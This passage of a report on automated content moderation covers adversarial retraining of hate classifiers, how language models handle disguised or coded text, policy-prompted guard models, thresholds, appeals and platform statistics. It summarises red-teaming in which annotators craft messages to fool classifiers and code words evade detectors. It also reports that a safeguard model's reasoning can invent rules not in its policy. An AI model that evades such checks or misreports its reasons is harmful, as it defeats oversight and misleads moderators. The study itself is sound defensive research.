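The first classifier was a transformer trained on 468,928 messages from 11 earlier collections. Annotators wrote messages to fool it and immediately saw whether they had succeeded. The researchers retrained it on these messages and had the annotators attack the new version, for four rounds in all. From the second round, half the messages were copies edited as little as possible to reverse the correct label, for example by changing the target from "black people" to "the local council".

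Annotators fooled the first classifier with 54.7% of their messages and the fourth with 27.7%, even though they had become more skilled. The classifiers' accuracy on the HateCheck tests rose from 60% to 95%.

The second version recognised 91% of HateCheck's hateful messages but only 67% of the harmless ones, a lower share than the first version. An operator who had stopped after this one round of retraining would have caught more abuse but also wrongly flagged more people. One likely reason for the drop is that 65% of the first round's messages were hateful and the researchers had counted each message five times in training. Later rounds, with equal numbers of hateful and harmless messages, raised accuracy on harmless messages to 93%.

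The final HateCheck result may somewhat overstate the classifier's performance, because the researchers had directed annotators to weaknesses similar to those HateCheck tests. The result also does not show how the classifier would handle ordinary traffic, where hate is far rarer than in the training data.

#### Retraining often

Frequent retraining helps a classifier keep up with new disguises, but the newest examples are not enough on their own. In the same project, a classifier trained only on fourth-round messages had a macro F1 of 0.70 on other messages from that round, while one trained on all the earlier data, but none from the fourth round, scored 0.76.

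Training on a few new examples can also make a model flag too many harmless messages. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, fine-tuned a small OpenAI language model, GPT-4o-mini, on ten disguised messages. For two kinds of disguise, its detection rate rose from less than 60% to more than 98%. But its false positive rate also rose, from 2% to more than 30%.

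Suppose 1,000 of a site's 100,000 comments are toxic and disguised in one of these ways. The fine-tuned model would catch about 380 more of them but wrongly flag nearly 28,000 more acceptable comments. Native speakers who checked its answers concluded that it still didn't understand the disguised text. It had apparently learned to treat unusual writing as toxic, although such writing is often innocent. For example, the letters "SR" can abbreviate the Chinese for "kill someone" or for "birthday".

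### How well language models resist disguise

Large language models are trained on text containing many misspellings and can often work out an unfamiliar one from the rest of the sentence. Code words are harder for them. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) tested seven models on 20 false statements about COVID-19, disguising up to about half the words in each, starting with those that mattered most to the verdict.

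GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80% of the statements at the highest level of respelling. When the statements used code words, it missed half of them after an average of 2.7 substitutions, and 80% at the second-highest level.

Heavy disguise is also a problem for the writer, because readers must still understand the message. When the researchers replaced a single word with an unfamiliar code word, GPT-4o-mini recovered the original only 40% of the time, but it could reconstruct most respelled words. They didn't test human readers, and people who share a code would do much better. The experiment concerned misinformation, so the percentages may not apply to abuse.

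Results on Chinese text are also mixed. Yang and colleagues found that nine language models were worse at detecting toxic messages that contained respellings, substituted characters or emojis. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested several models on coded language in online reviews, and none was best on every measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews but lost precision, a trade-off that older filters also faced.

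Better instructions may help language models catch coded language. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of the ways people disguise meaning and tested them on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. They report that a comprehensive description is useful for detecting new coded language. All these tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. Even a very capable model can miss a code word that a group invented last week, but a moderator who notices it can add its meaning to the model's instructions the same day, without collecting labels or retraining the model.

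## Language models that apply a written policy

A trained classifier has to infer the rule its annotators followed from what the flagged examples have in common, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. A large language model can instead be given the rule when it is used, as a paragraph of text called the policy prompt. The operator changes the rule by editing this text. Retraining a classifier after a policy change typically takes weeks of data collection, labelling and training, according to *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026).

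### One moderation call

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a typical layout. The program joins an instruction, the policy and the message into one text, and the model returns a label, a probability and its reasoning. Suppose a news site has three rules:

1. Remove comments that insult another commenter.
2. Allow insults aimed at politicians.
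3. Allow comments that quote an insult in order to object to it.

A reader writes "The minister is an idiot". The call might then look like this:

- Policy: the three rules, after an instruction to decide whether the comment breaks them.
- Message: "The minister is an idiot".
- Reasoning: "Idiot" is an insult, but its target is a minister, so rule 2 allows it.
- Verdict: no violation, with a 5% probability that the comment breaks the policy.

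The probability comes from the way a language model writes. Before each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a number. *Shieldstral* (2026), which describes a small moderation model, turns the numbers for "yes, this is a violation" and "no" into a score:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If $z_{\text{yes}}$ is 1 and $z_{\text{no}}$ is 4, the score is 0.05. The site compares this score with a threshold, as it would any other classifier's score.

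If an editor changes rule 2 to "Remove insults aimed at politicians too", the model should now remove the comment about the minister, with no change to its weights. Both versions of the rule prohibit "You are an idiot" when it is addressed to another reader. A fine-tuned transformer would need new labels for comments about politicians and another round of training.

### From fixed categories to any policy

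OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which Markov and colleagues described in 2022, uses a language model but still works like a trained classifier. According to Mazzoni and Failla's *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), OpenAI built it using a fixed list of categories such as hate and self-harm, written labelling instructions, quality checks, and active learning, in which the program helps choose which examples people label next. The current version, omni-moderation, builds on GPT-4o and covers thirteen categories.

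A newspaper can't give OpenAI's moderation endpoint its own rules. *Digital Guardians* (2025) compared GPT-4, Perspective and the endpoint on comments from German newspapers, and notes that Perspective and the endpoint defined harmful speech differently from the test labels. When either service's answer didn't match the label, the service could therefore have misread the comment or correctly applied a different definition. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found OpenAI's newer moderation model, omni-moderation, slightly more robust than its older one, but none of the nine detectors in the study withstood deliberate attacks.

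In 2023 OpenAI introduced moderation tools that used GPT-4. *The History of Automated Text Moderation* lists them among the first products of the "zero-shot" phase, in which a model needs a description of the unwanted text but no labelled examples. Several start-ups offered similar services the same year.

Models of GPT-4's size are slow and expensive, so developers also trained smaller guard models. Meta's Llama Guard checks users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's answers against a list of forbidden categories in its prompt. Google's ShieldGemma has a similar purpose. Hartmann and colleagues describe both as taking their definitions from a policy prompt, while Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, class ShieldGemma's policies as predefined. Both descriptions can be fair if a model accepts a definition in its prompt but mostly applies the one it learned in training.

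### Training a model to read the rule

CoPE, short for Content Policy Evaluator, is an attempt to train a model to apply whatever policy it is given. If every policy in the training data banned slurs, a model could learn to flag slurs without using the policy text. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore used policies that contradict one another. The same message had the label "violation" under a strict policy and "no violation" under a lenient one, so the model could get both right only by using the policy text.

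This works only if the policies are clear. The researchers wrote each policy, had a language model reword it without changing its meaning, and used a tool that runs on GPT-4 to label the same messages under both wordings. They manually checked the messages that got different labels, revised the unclear wording and repeated the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. They then made four stricter or looser versions of each finished policy. For some subjects, they also made versions that differed in a single definition, such as one protected group.

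The resulting model has nine billion weights, runs on one graphics card and outputs a single token, 0 or 1, in under a fifth of a second. The table gives F1 scores from Chakrabarti and colleagues.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Hate speech, public Ethos benchmark | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Toxicity | 0.90 | 0.75 | – | – |
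| Harassment | 0.73 | 0.30 | – | 0.52 |

CoPE's lead almost disappears on Ethos, the only test here that uses labels and a definition from outside the CoPE team. The researchers tested CoPE on policies they had kept out of its training, but these came from the same process as the training policies, so CoPE may have benefited from familiarity with the team's writing style. GPT-4o scored low on harassment because it caught only 17% of the cases, although everything it flagged was harassment.

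OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in two sizes, writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It follows an earlier internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. In the hardest test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each model had to apply several policies to a text and scored only if it got all of them right. The larger safeguard model scored on 46.3% of the texts, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 and 32.5% for the general model from which OpenAI had adapted it.

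Those figures understate the models' accuracy on individual policies, because a model that is right about each policy 86% of the time, independently, gets five in a row right only 47% of the time. But OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, so a trained classifier may remain better for a stable rule with plenty of examples.

Several models released in 2026 are smaller or faster. Shieldstral, released in July, has three billion weights and answers one yes-or-no question about a text, such as "Does this content promote violence?" Many texts appear twice in its 54.1 million training examples, once with a question about a rule the text breaks and once with a question about a neighbouring rule it doesn't break. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a model for chatbots, released in June, that accepts extra rules at the time of use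 and has a fast mode that gives only a label and a category. Mazzoni and Failla tested two "System One Models", Jev and Laya, which take a written policy but return a choice or a probability without generating text.

### A test on Bluesky posts

Developers usually report scores on collections that contain a lot of abuse. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested models on 4,000 Bluesky posts, many with images. Members of the team had labelled the posts. The team judged 27 of the 1,000 posts drawn at random to be unsafe. Another 1,000 posts came from verified organisations such as newspapers and universities, and all of these were safe. Each model received Bluesky's policy, which is about 3,000 words long, except in the row marked "own categories".

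| Model | Precision, random posts | Recall, random posts | F1, random posts | Safe posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0% |
| Llama 4 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 2% |
| Llama Guard 4, own categories | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 15% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 4% |
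| Shieldstral | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 7% |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0% |

General models did much better than the specialised guard models. Llama Guard 4 is a version of Llama 4 with extra safety training, which made it worse at this task. Giving it Bluesky's policy reduced its false alarms, but it still did much worse than Llama 4. Shieldstral flagged 34% of the random posts. Its developers report an average F1 of 0.85 on text benchmarks, where harmful examples are presumably far more common than 2.7%.

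The gap between Gemini and Bluesky's own system may be smaller than the table suggests. Elsewhere, the same paper reports that Bluesky had labelled 0.6% of the random posts, or six posts. If all six labels were correct, Bluesky's recall would be 22% instead of 12%. There are so few unsafe posts that the difference in recall between Gemini and GPT-5.6 amounts to only two or three of them. The labels used to score the systems also did not come from expert moderators. The scores combine every kind of harm, so they don't show how well the models catch implicit hate.

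When the models had only a one-line description of each category, they flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved their flagging rates and raised F1 by up to 25%. An operator who only asks "Is this toxic?" is therefore likely to get a stricter filter than intended.

### Rules or precedents

A moderation prompt can contain written rules or examples of past decisions. Majumdar and colleagues replaced the detailed rules for each of Bluesky's labels with ten typical past decisions. Gemini's F1 barely changed, at 0.59, but each run cost 2.7 times as much because the examples and their images took up so much of the prompt. For GPT-5.6, the cost rose 32-fold. When the researchers chose the past decisions that most resembled the new post, the models flagged too many posts, especially as "rude".

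Mazzoni and Failla had better results with similar precedents, at least for Jev, which more often picked the exact rule that a post had broken. Precedents often changed how many posts Laya flagged without making it better at telling good posts from bad. *Case as Judge* replaces the long prompt with a system called CaseLaw, which finds similar cases in a library and decides by a vote of their labels, so a moderator changes the policy by editing the library. The researchers tested it on 50,000 posts, 10,000 of which needed a different label after a policy change.

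### When the policy conflicts with the model's training

A policy prompt is useful only if the model follows it when it would otherwise have decided differently. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested this with 13 models on requests that people might send to a chatbot, which professional annotators had labelled. The models agreed well with the annotators when given an ordinary safety policy, but equally well without one, so this agreement is little evidence that they used the policy.

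The researchers then changed the rules. Under one version, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, even a neutral question about a sensitive subject, such as where to find help for self-harm, was a violation. On 779 requests in four languages, the models changed about 5% of their verdicts, when they should have changed more than 15%.

The models could apply the new rules better than this suggests. When the researchers kept the definitions but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2", the models changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most also handled an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, although Claude models and one other got 15% to 45% of the answers wrong when the requests were dangerous in the ordinary sense. The word "unsafe" apparently makes the models apply a boundary they learned in training,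 so an operator with unusual rules may get better results by avoiding the word.

Explaining an unfamiliar word worked better than changing a rule. The researchers wrote 194 requests that used slang or mentioned events from after July 2024. Adding a short explanation of the new term raised F1 by 0.06 on average, though some models hardly benefited. This supports countering code words by adding their meanings to the prompt.

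### Rewording the same policy

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, changed the wording of a policy without changing its meaning. Three annotators had to agree that every reworded version kept the original's scope, exceptions and strictness. The texts were records of AI agents' actions rather than comments.

Language models can give different answers to an identical prompt, so the researchers first measured how often that happened and subtracted it:

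$$\text{excess flips} = \text{flips after rewording} - \text{flips on repeating the same prompt}$$

The table's third column shows the effect of moving the policy's exceptions into their own section at the front. The last column shows how many verdicts changed when the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one.

| Model | Flips on repeating the prompt | Excess flips after moving exceptions | Flips from strict to lenient policy |
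|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Almost every change in the last column was from "unsafe" to "safe", so these models did respond to the policy. This is hard to reconcile with Alloula and colleagues' finding that models tended to keep their own judgments despite the policy. One possible reason for the difference is that Weng and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous cases, where a model's default judgment is weaker. Another is that they changed how much risk a policy tolerated, whereas Alloula and colleagues reversed whole categories.

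The first four models are small and cheap. GPT-5.6-sol, the only top-level model in the test, had no excess flips, so rewording may become less of a problem as models improve. Its verdict still changed on 6.3% of repeated prompts. The rate for ordinary comments would probably be lower, since most are easy to judge, but two users who post the same borderline comment could get different verdicts.

For *Building an LLM-Powered Content Moderation Bot in the Classroom*, Grossman, Mensah and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 Stanford students who had made moderation bots for the chat service Discord. The students complained that small changes in phrasing mattered too much, but they also found the bots more accurate than expected. When a student and a bot disagreed, a closer look often supported the bot's decision.

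### Different models, different verdicts

A site that switches models may in effect change how it moderates, even if it keeps the same written policy. Weng and colleagues found that pairs of models agreed on 63% to 88% of the same cases. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites research in which models often disagreed markedly about the same content.

Majumdar and colleagues studied why models applying the same policy disagree. They asked Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 to cite the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported each verdict. When the models agreed, they mostly cited the same rules. When Gemma called a post rude and Qwen called it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. Two of the researchers then judged which model was right, and their agreement was also low (a kappa of 0.27). Many of these disagreements come from gaps in the policy that a better model would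 not fix.

Other differences are harder to defend. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested models on hateful sentences that were identical except for the group they attacked. Two models missed attacks on women more often than attacks on other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. When given a definition of hate speech that didn't mention immigrants, one model stopped classifying attacks on immigrants as hate speech. That is arguably correct, since the definition left them out, but it means a careless omission in a policy can remove a group's protection.

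### Cost and cascades

Majumdar and colleagues paid up to $49 for Gemini 3.5 and $63 for GPT-5.6 to judge their 4,000 posts with the full policy, or about 1.2 and 1.6 cents a post. The table applies their costs to a site with a million messages a day. Their posts included images, so a site with only text would pay less.

| Arrangement | Calls a day | Gemini 3.5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every message, short category descriptions | 1,000,000 | $6,500 | $4,250 |
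| Every message, full policy | 1,000,000 | $12,250 | $15,750 |
| 5% of messages, full policy | 50,000 | $613 | $788 |

Checking every message against the full policy would cost $4.5 million to $5.7 million a year. A longer policy would cost more, and Meta's is about 26,000 words long, nearly nine times the length of Bluesky's. The operator could instead run an open model. Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy in the researchers' set-up, so a million messages a day would need 15 copies running around the clock. CoPE takes a fifth of a second per message, so it would need three graphics cards if traffic were perfectly even.

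The 5% row is for a cascade, in which a small classifier that needs little computing power scores every message and clears the ones that look harmless, and the language model judges the rest. OpenAI uses this arrangement for subjects such as biology and self-harm. It also runs some checks after the content has appeared, so that users don't have to wait. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of all computing power in some of its recent launches.

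A cascade can also improve precision. In the first section's example, 1% of a million comments are toxic, and a detector catches 90% of the toxic comments and wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable ones. Suppose that detector is the language model, and a classifier that needs little compute first passes it 50,000 comments, including 9,500 of the 10,000 toxic ones.

| Arrangement | Toxic comments flagged | Acceptable comments flagged | Precision | Recall |
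|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% | 90% |
| Cascade, unrelated mistakes | 8,550 | 810 | 91% | 85.5% |
| Cascade, same mistakes | 8,550 | 19,800 | 30% | 85.5% |

If the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, the classifier clears most of the comments that the language model would have wrongly flagged. If both wrongly flag the same harmless comments, such as those in African American English, the only benefit is a lower cost, and real systems will fall somewhere between these two cases.

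The cascade also loses some of the flexibility of a policy prompt. If the site adds a rule against fake product reviews, the language model can apply it at once, but a first-stage classifier trained on insults will clear nearly every fake review before it reaches the language model. The operator then needs new labels to retrain the classifier, or has to send far more messages to the expensive language model.

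### Explanations, versions and power

Moderators may trust a verdict more when it comes with an explanation, but the explanation can be wrong. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include made-up content, such as rules that aren't in the policy it was given. CoPE avoids this problem by giving no explanation, so it can't help users who want to know why a comment was removed.

Explanations still carry some information, since those from Gemma and Qwen cited different rules when the models' verdicts differed. A moderator can also test an explanation by deleting the rule it cites and running the comment again. If the verdict stays the same, something other than that rule must have supported it.

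Hartmann and colleagues also complain that people track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of Perspective's models. A site can fix this fairly easily by saving a dated copy of every prompt version, downloading an open model such as CoPE or gpt-oss-safeguard, and continuing to use that copy. It could then rerun the original decision on appeal, though the result might still differ because of the random variation that Weng and colleagues measured.

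The objection about power has no technical fix. Hartmann and colleagues point out that whoever writes a policy prompt chooses the definition, and the writer can be a government. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite a finding that laws in at least 21 countries require or encourage platforms to use machine learning against disfavoured political, social or religious speech, and accept that a model like theirs could make such censorship more effective. They propose licences that forbid mass surveillance, but recognise that these are hard to enforce. *The History of Automated Text Moderation* records a related worry that a machine will not refuse an order, as a human censor might.

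Chakrabarti and colleagues reply that cheap models that can apply a written policy also help small communities, which could write their own standards instead of adopting those of a large platform. Somebody has always chosen the definitions that moderation systems apply, and the instructions given to annotators were often secret. A rule in plain language is at least easier to publish and dispute. How much power a policy's author gains depends on how closely the model follows the policy. If the model changes only a third of the verdicts it should, as in the tests by Alloula and colleagues, the company that trained it keeps much of that power.

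### The six test comments

The table shows what a capable language model should do under two policies. The first is Perspective's definition of toxicity, with a note that the writer is addressing a stranger. The second is to remove only threats and attacks on social groups.

| Comment | Careful human | Perspective's definition | Threats and attacks on groups only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are an idiot" | Flag | Flag | Leave up |
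| "You are not an idiot" | Leave up | Leave up | Leave up |
| "Your brain is a bowl of jello" | Flag | Flag | Leave up |
| "I am a gay man" | Leave up | Leave up | Leave up |
| "I live in Scunthorpe" | Leave up | Leave up | Leave up |
| "You are an 1d10t" | Flag | Flag | Leave up |

The fine-tuned transformer could also match the careful human on all six, but unlike the language model, it would need suitable labelled examples of negation, disguised spelling and insults about food.

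The operator of a keyword list could get the result in the last column by deleting "idiot" from the list. But a keyword list can't express a rule that allows insults to politicians but not to other readers. A language model can apply that rule, unless training has made it so sensitive to insults that it flags "You are an idiot" regardless of the policy.

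## Thresholds, human review and appeals on large platforms

Even when a language model is given a written policy, it returns a probability that a post violates the policy, and the platform has to decide how high that probability must be before a post comes down. The platform also has to decide which posts a person should check and how users can appeal.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a wrongful removal costs $a$, a missed violation costs $b$ and a correct decision costs nothing. If a post has a probability $p$ of breaking the rule, removing it costs $(1-p)a$ on average and leaving it up costs $pb$. Removal is the cheaper choice when

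$$pb > (1-p)a, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. The table applies the formula to 1,000 posts that each have a 30% probability of breaking a rule, so about 300 of them do.

| Priority | $a$ | $b$ | Threshold | Cost of removing all 1,000 | Cost of leaving them up | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid missed violations | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 700 | 1,200 | Remove |
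| Avoid wrongful removals | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 2,800 | 300 | Leave up |

The first row might suit threats of violence, and the second might suit mild rudeness. The same classifier can therefore look strict or lenient, depending on what its operator wants. *Automated Content Moderation* (Keller, 2022) likewise describes classifiers' performance as highly dependent on the trade-offs platforms make.

The formula works only if the score is a true probability. Perspective's scores were much too high on ordinary sites, so an operator would first have to correct them with human labels. Even with accurate scores, a post that barely crosses a threshold of 0.8 has a one in five chance of being acceptable. Most removed posts score higher than that, so precision will be above 80%.

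### Human review between two thresholds

A platform can also pay someone to look at the post. If a review costs $c$ and reviewers are always right, review is the cheapest option when

$$\frac{c}{b} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{a}$$

This gives two thresholds. The software leaves up posts that score below the lower one, removes posts that score above the upper one, and queues the rest for human review. Reviewers make mistakes too, which narrows the range of posts worth sending them. In the next table, both kinds of mistake carry a penalty of 10.

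| Cost of a review | Reviewers' error rate | Posts worth reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | Between 0.1 and 0.9 |
| 1 | 10% | Between 0.2 and 0.8 |
| 3 | 10% | Between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 4 | 10% | None |

In the last row, both thresholds are 0.5, the value the first formula gives when the two mistakes are equally bad. A platform that loses reviewers, or decides they are too expensive, moves down this table and lets software decide more of the doubtful cases.

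Facebook has used a version of this arrangement for years. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, explains that the company set a high threshold for automatic removal because a lower one would also remove posts that describe or condemn hate speech. If the software was less certain, it could send the post to a reviewer or show it to fewer people. Showing a post to fewer people does less harm than removal if the software is wrong, but the author may never find out and so never object.

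Human review doesn't always settle a doubtful case. Meta's software flagged one video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament 45 times as possible incitement to violence. Two reviewers then disagreed about whether it broke the rules, and the company's policy experts decided that it didn't. Meta referred the case to the Oversight Board, a panel it created and funds to review its decisions, and the Board agreed in 2024 that the video should stay up.

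### What appeals can correct

An appeal gives the platform a second chance to judge a post, often with an explanation from its author. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If authors appeal 30% of the wrong removals and 5% of the correct ones, the platform gets 75 appeals. If it decides them all correctly, it restores 30 posts.

In this example, 40% of appeals succeed even though only 10% of removals were mistakes, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Most removals can therefore be correct even when the success rate of appeals is high. Mistakes can also be more common than the number of restored posts suggests, since 70 of the 100 wrongly removed posts never come back.

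Until recently, the Oversight Board heard users' appeals only about individual posts. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* reports that the Board planned a pilot for reviewing penalties against whole accounts. These penalties can do more damage than the removal of a single post, because a person may lose years of posts and contacts.

### Deadlines and missing reviewers

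Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) of 2017 required large social networks to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other illegal posts within a week. Companies that systematically failed to do so faced fines of up to €50 million, but the law set no fine for removing lawful posts.

If a platform considers a wrongful removal four times as bad as a missed violation, it should remove a post only when the estimated probability of a violation is above 0.8. If the risk of a fine makes the two errors equally bad, that threshold falls to 0.5. The law put less pressure than this on decisions about single posts, because fines were for systematic failures. Gorwa and colleagues argue that such short deadlines effectively required platforms to look for illegal posts with software. They describe the companies as "cagey" about how their systems work, so it is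 hard to know how much the law changed any threshold.

During the pandemic in 2020, platforms suddenly had fewer moderators while people were spending more time online, and software took over much of the work. In April of that year, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, warned that the change should be transparent, open to appeal and temporary. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), York and McSherry of the EFF write that the change became permanent.

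According to Silicon Republic's *Facebook claims hate speech amounts to around 0.1pc of content viewed*, Facebook acted on 5.5 million hate speech posts in the last quarter of 2019 and 22.1 million in the third quarter of 2020. Over the same period, its removals of posts about suicide and self-injury fell from 5.1 million to 1.3 million.

A shortage of reviewers could explain both changes if software could handle much of the hate speech but people had to judge the posts about self-harm. Facebook had also widened its hate speech rules to cover blackface, for example. Removal counts can't separate these causes because they also depend on how much people post.

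### What the proactive rate leaves out

Platforms have often described the success of their software with the proactive rate, the share of removed posts that the company found before a user reported them:

$$\text{proactive rate} = \frac{\text{removals the company found first}}{\text{all removals}}$$

Missed posts don't appear anywhere in this formula. The next table shows three ways to moderate a site with 100,000 hateful posts.

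| | Found first and removed | Removed after a report | Proactive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 3,880 | 120 | 97% | 4.0% |
| Less time spent on reports | 3,880 | 40 | 99% | 3.9% |
| Better software and more time on reports | 30,000 | 20,000 | 60% | 50% |

The third system removes more than twelve times as much hate speech as the first but has a much lower proactive rate. The second has the highest rate because it ignores more of its users' reports.

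In 2021 Frances Haugen, a data scientist at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research that differed sharply from the company's public figures. Gizmodo reports that in a September 2019 post, an employee cited estimates that Facebook acted on about 2% of the hate speech on the platform. The employee thought Facebook could reach at most 10% to 20% in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy. A 2021 study, quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower*, estimated that Facebook acted on "as little as 3-5% of hate" and about 0.6% of violence and incitement.

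Mark Zuckerberg had told Congress in 2020 that Facebook removed 94% of the hate speech it found, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). That statement and the leaked estimates can both be true, because the 94% excludes hate speech the company never found. But a listener could easily have thought he meant that Facebook removed nearly all hate speech.

Facebook objected that the leaked figures were incomplete. ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech*, which summarises reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, explains that the 3% to 5% was a share of hate speech views and counted only posts that AI had removed, leaving out posts that Facebook had shown to fewer people. Rosen agreed that the proactive rate, by then over 97%, "doesn't tell us what we are missing", and asked people to judge the company by prevalence, the share of content views that are of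 hate speech. Prevalence was 0.05% and had fallen by almost half in nine months.

Prevalence is a better measure because it counts what people see, including posts the software missed. But it can be low simply because most posts are about something else. If removals had prevented only 5% of hate speech views, prevalence without them would have been about 0.053% instead of 0.05%. The recent fall in prevalence is stronger evidence for Facebook, which credited a significant portion of it to AI, though outsiders can't tell how much came from removing posts and how much from showing them to fewer people.

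The *Journal* also reported that Facebook had cut the time reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech. This allegedly "inflated the apparent success" of Facebook's AI in public statistics, according to Citi Newsroom's account of the report. The second row of the table shows how that could happen without anyone falsifying a number.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Since February 2024, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required online services to publish moderation reports that include the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated systems, figures that a company can't improve just by ignoring complaints. The act doesn't define accuracy, but Agarwal and colleagues quote a later regulation that requires "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content". The largest platforms must break down their accuracy by official EU language.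 Every platform must also explain how it calculated the figures, which matters because two platforms that search for missed violations in different ways could publish very different recall for equally good software.

A common template for transparency reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) took effect in July 2025, and the first reports using it were due in February 2026. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), people can now easily compare the number of moderation decisions across platforms. They can also check each report against a public database of individual decisions.

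*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) made this check and found that all eight platforms in its sample had departed from the instructions in significant ways. The template had made the reports look more alike, but the platforms still interpreted their duties differently. The study advises caution in comparing the reports, which weakens the Commission's main claim for the template.

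The act gives platforms reasons both to lower their thresholds and to raise them. Platforms can face penalties if they handle illegal content badly, but they must also explain removals to users and let them complain. Qualified staff must supervise how these complaints are handled, and software alone can't decide them. A platform that lowers its thresholds to avoid missing illegal posts will therefore have more complaints to handle.

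### Meta raises its thresholds

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would raise the confidence threshold its filters had to meet before removing a post. Meta would use the filters mainly for illegal content and severe violations, and would act on most other violations only after a user reported them. "It means we're going to catch less bad stuff", he said, but Meta would also remove fewer innocent people's posts (quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid*).

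Zuckerberg's stated reason was that the filters made too many mistakes. He made the announcement two weeks before Donald Trump, whose supporters had long accused Facebook of censoring conservatives, returned to the presidency. The timing doesn't prove a political motive, and the mistakes were real. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong. Meta was removing millions of posts a day, not counting large spam attacks, so hundreds of thousands of removals a day may have been mistakes.

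Meta said it had halved its moderation mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. It had switched off some of its least reliable systems, raised thresholds and sometimes required more than one review before a removal. But it had also removed less content. A filter that removes half as many posts with the same accuracy makes half as many mistakes, so this figure alone doesn't show that the remaining removals were more accurate.

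The table shows the two kinds of violation that became more common on Facebook.

| Violation | Share of views before | Share of views after | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying and harassment | 0.06–0.07% | 0.07–0.08% | A spike in sharing in March |
| Violent and graphic content | 0.06–0.07% | About 0.09% | More sharing, and work to reduce mistakes |

Meta calls both increases small. They are small relative to all views, but people saw roughly 30% to 50% more violent and graphic content than before. The prevalence of most other violations hardly changed. This suggests that many of the posts Meta stopped removing were either acceptable or seen by few people, which supports its decision. But the figures come from Meta, and they are averages across all users, so the increase could be larger for the people whom bullies target most.

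### Replacing reviewers with AI

Meta's 2025 report also describes an early use of language models in review queues. If a model was highly confident that a post broke no rule, it removed the post from the queue so that reviewers could spend their time on more likely violations.

In March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would introduce more advanced AI across its apps, wherever the new systems consistently outperformed existing methods, and rely less on the outside firms that supply many of its reviewers (Meta, 2026). People would still make the most serious decisions, such as those on reports to the police and appeals against the loss of an account.

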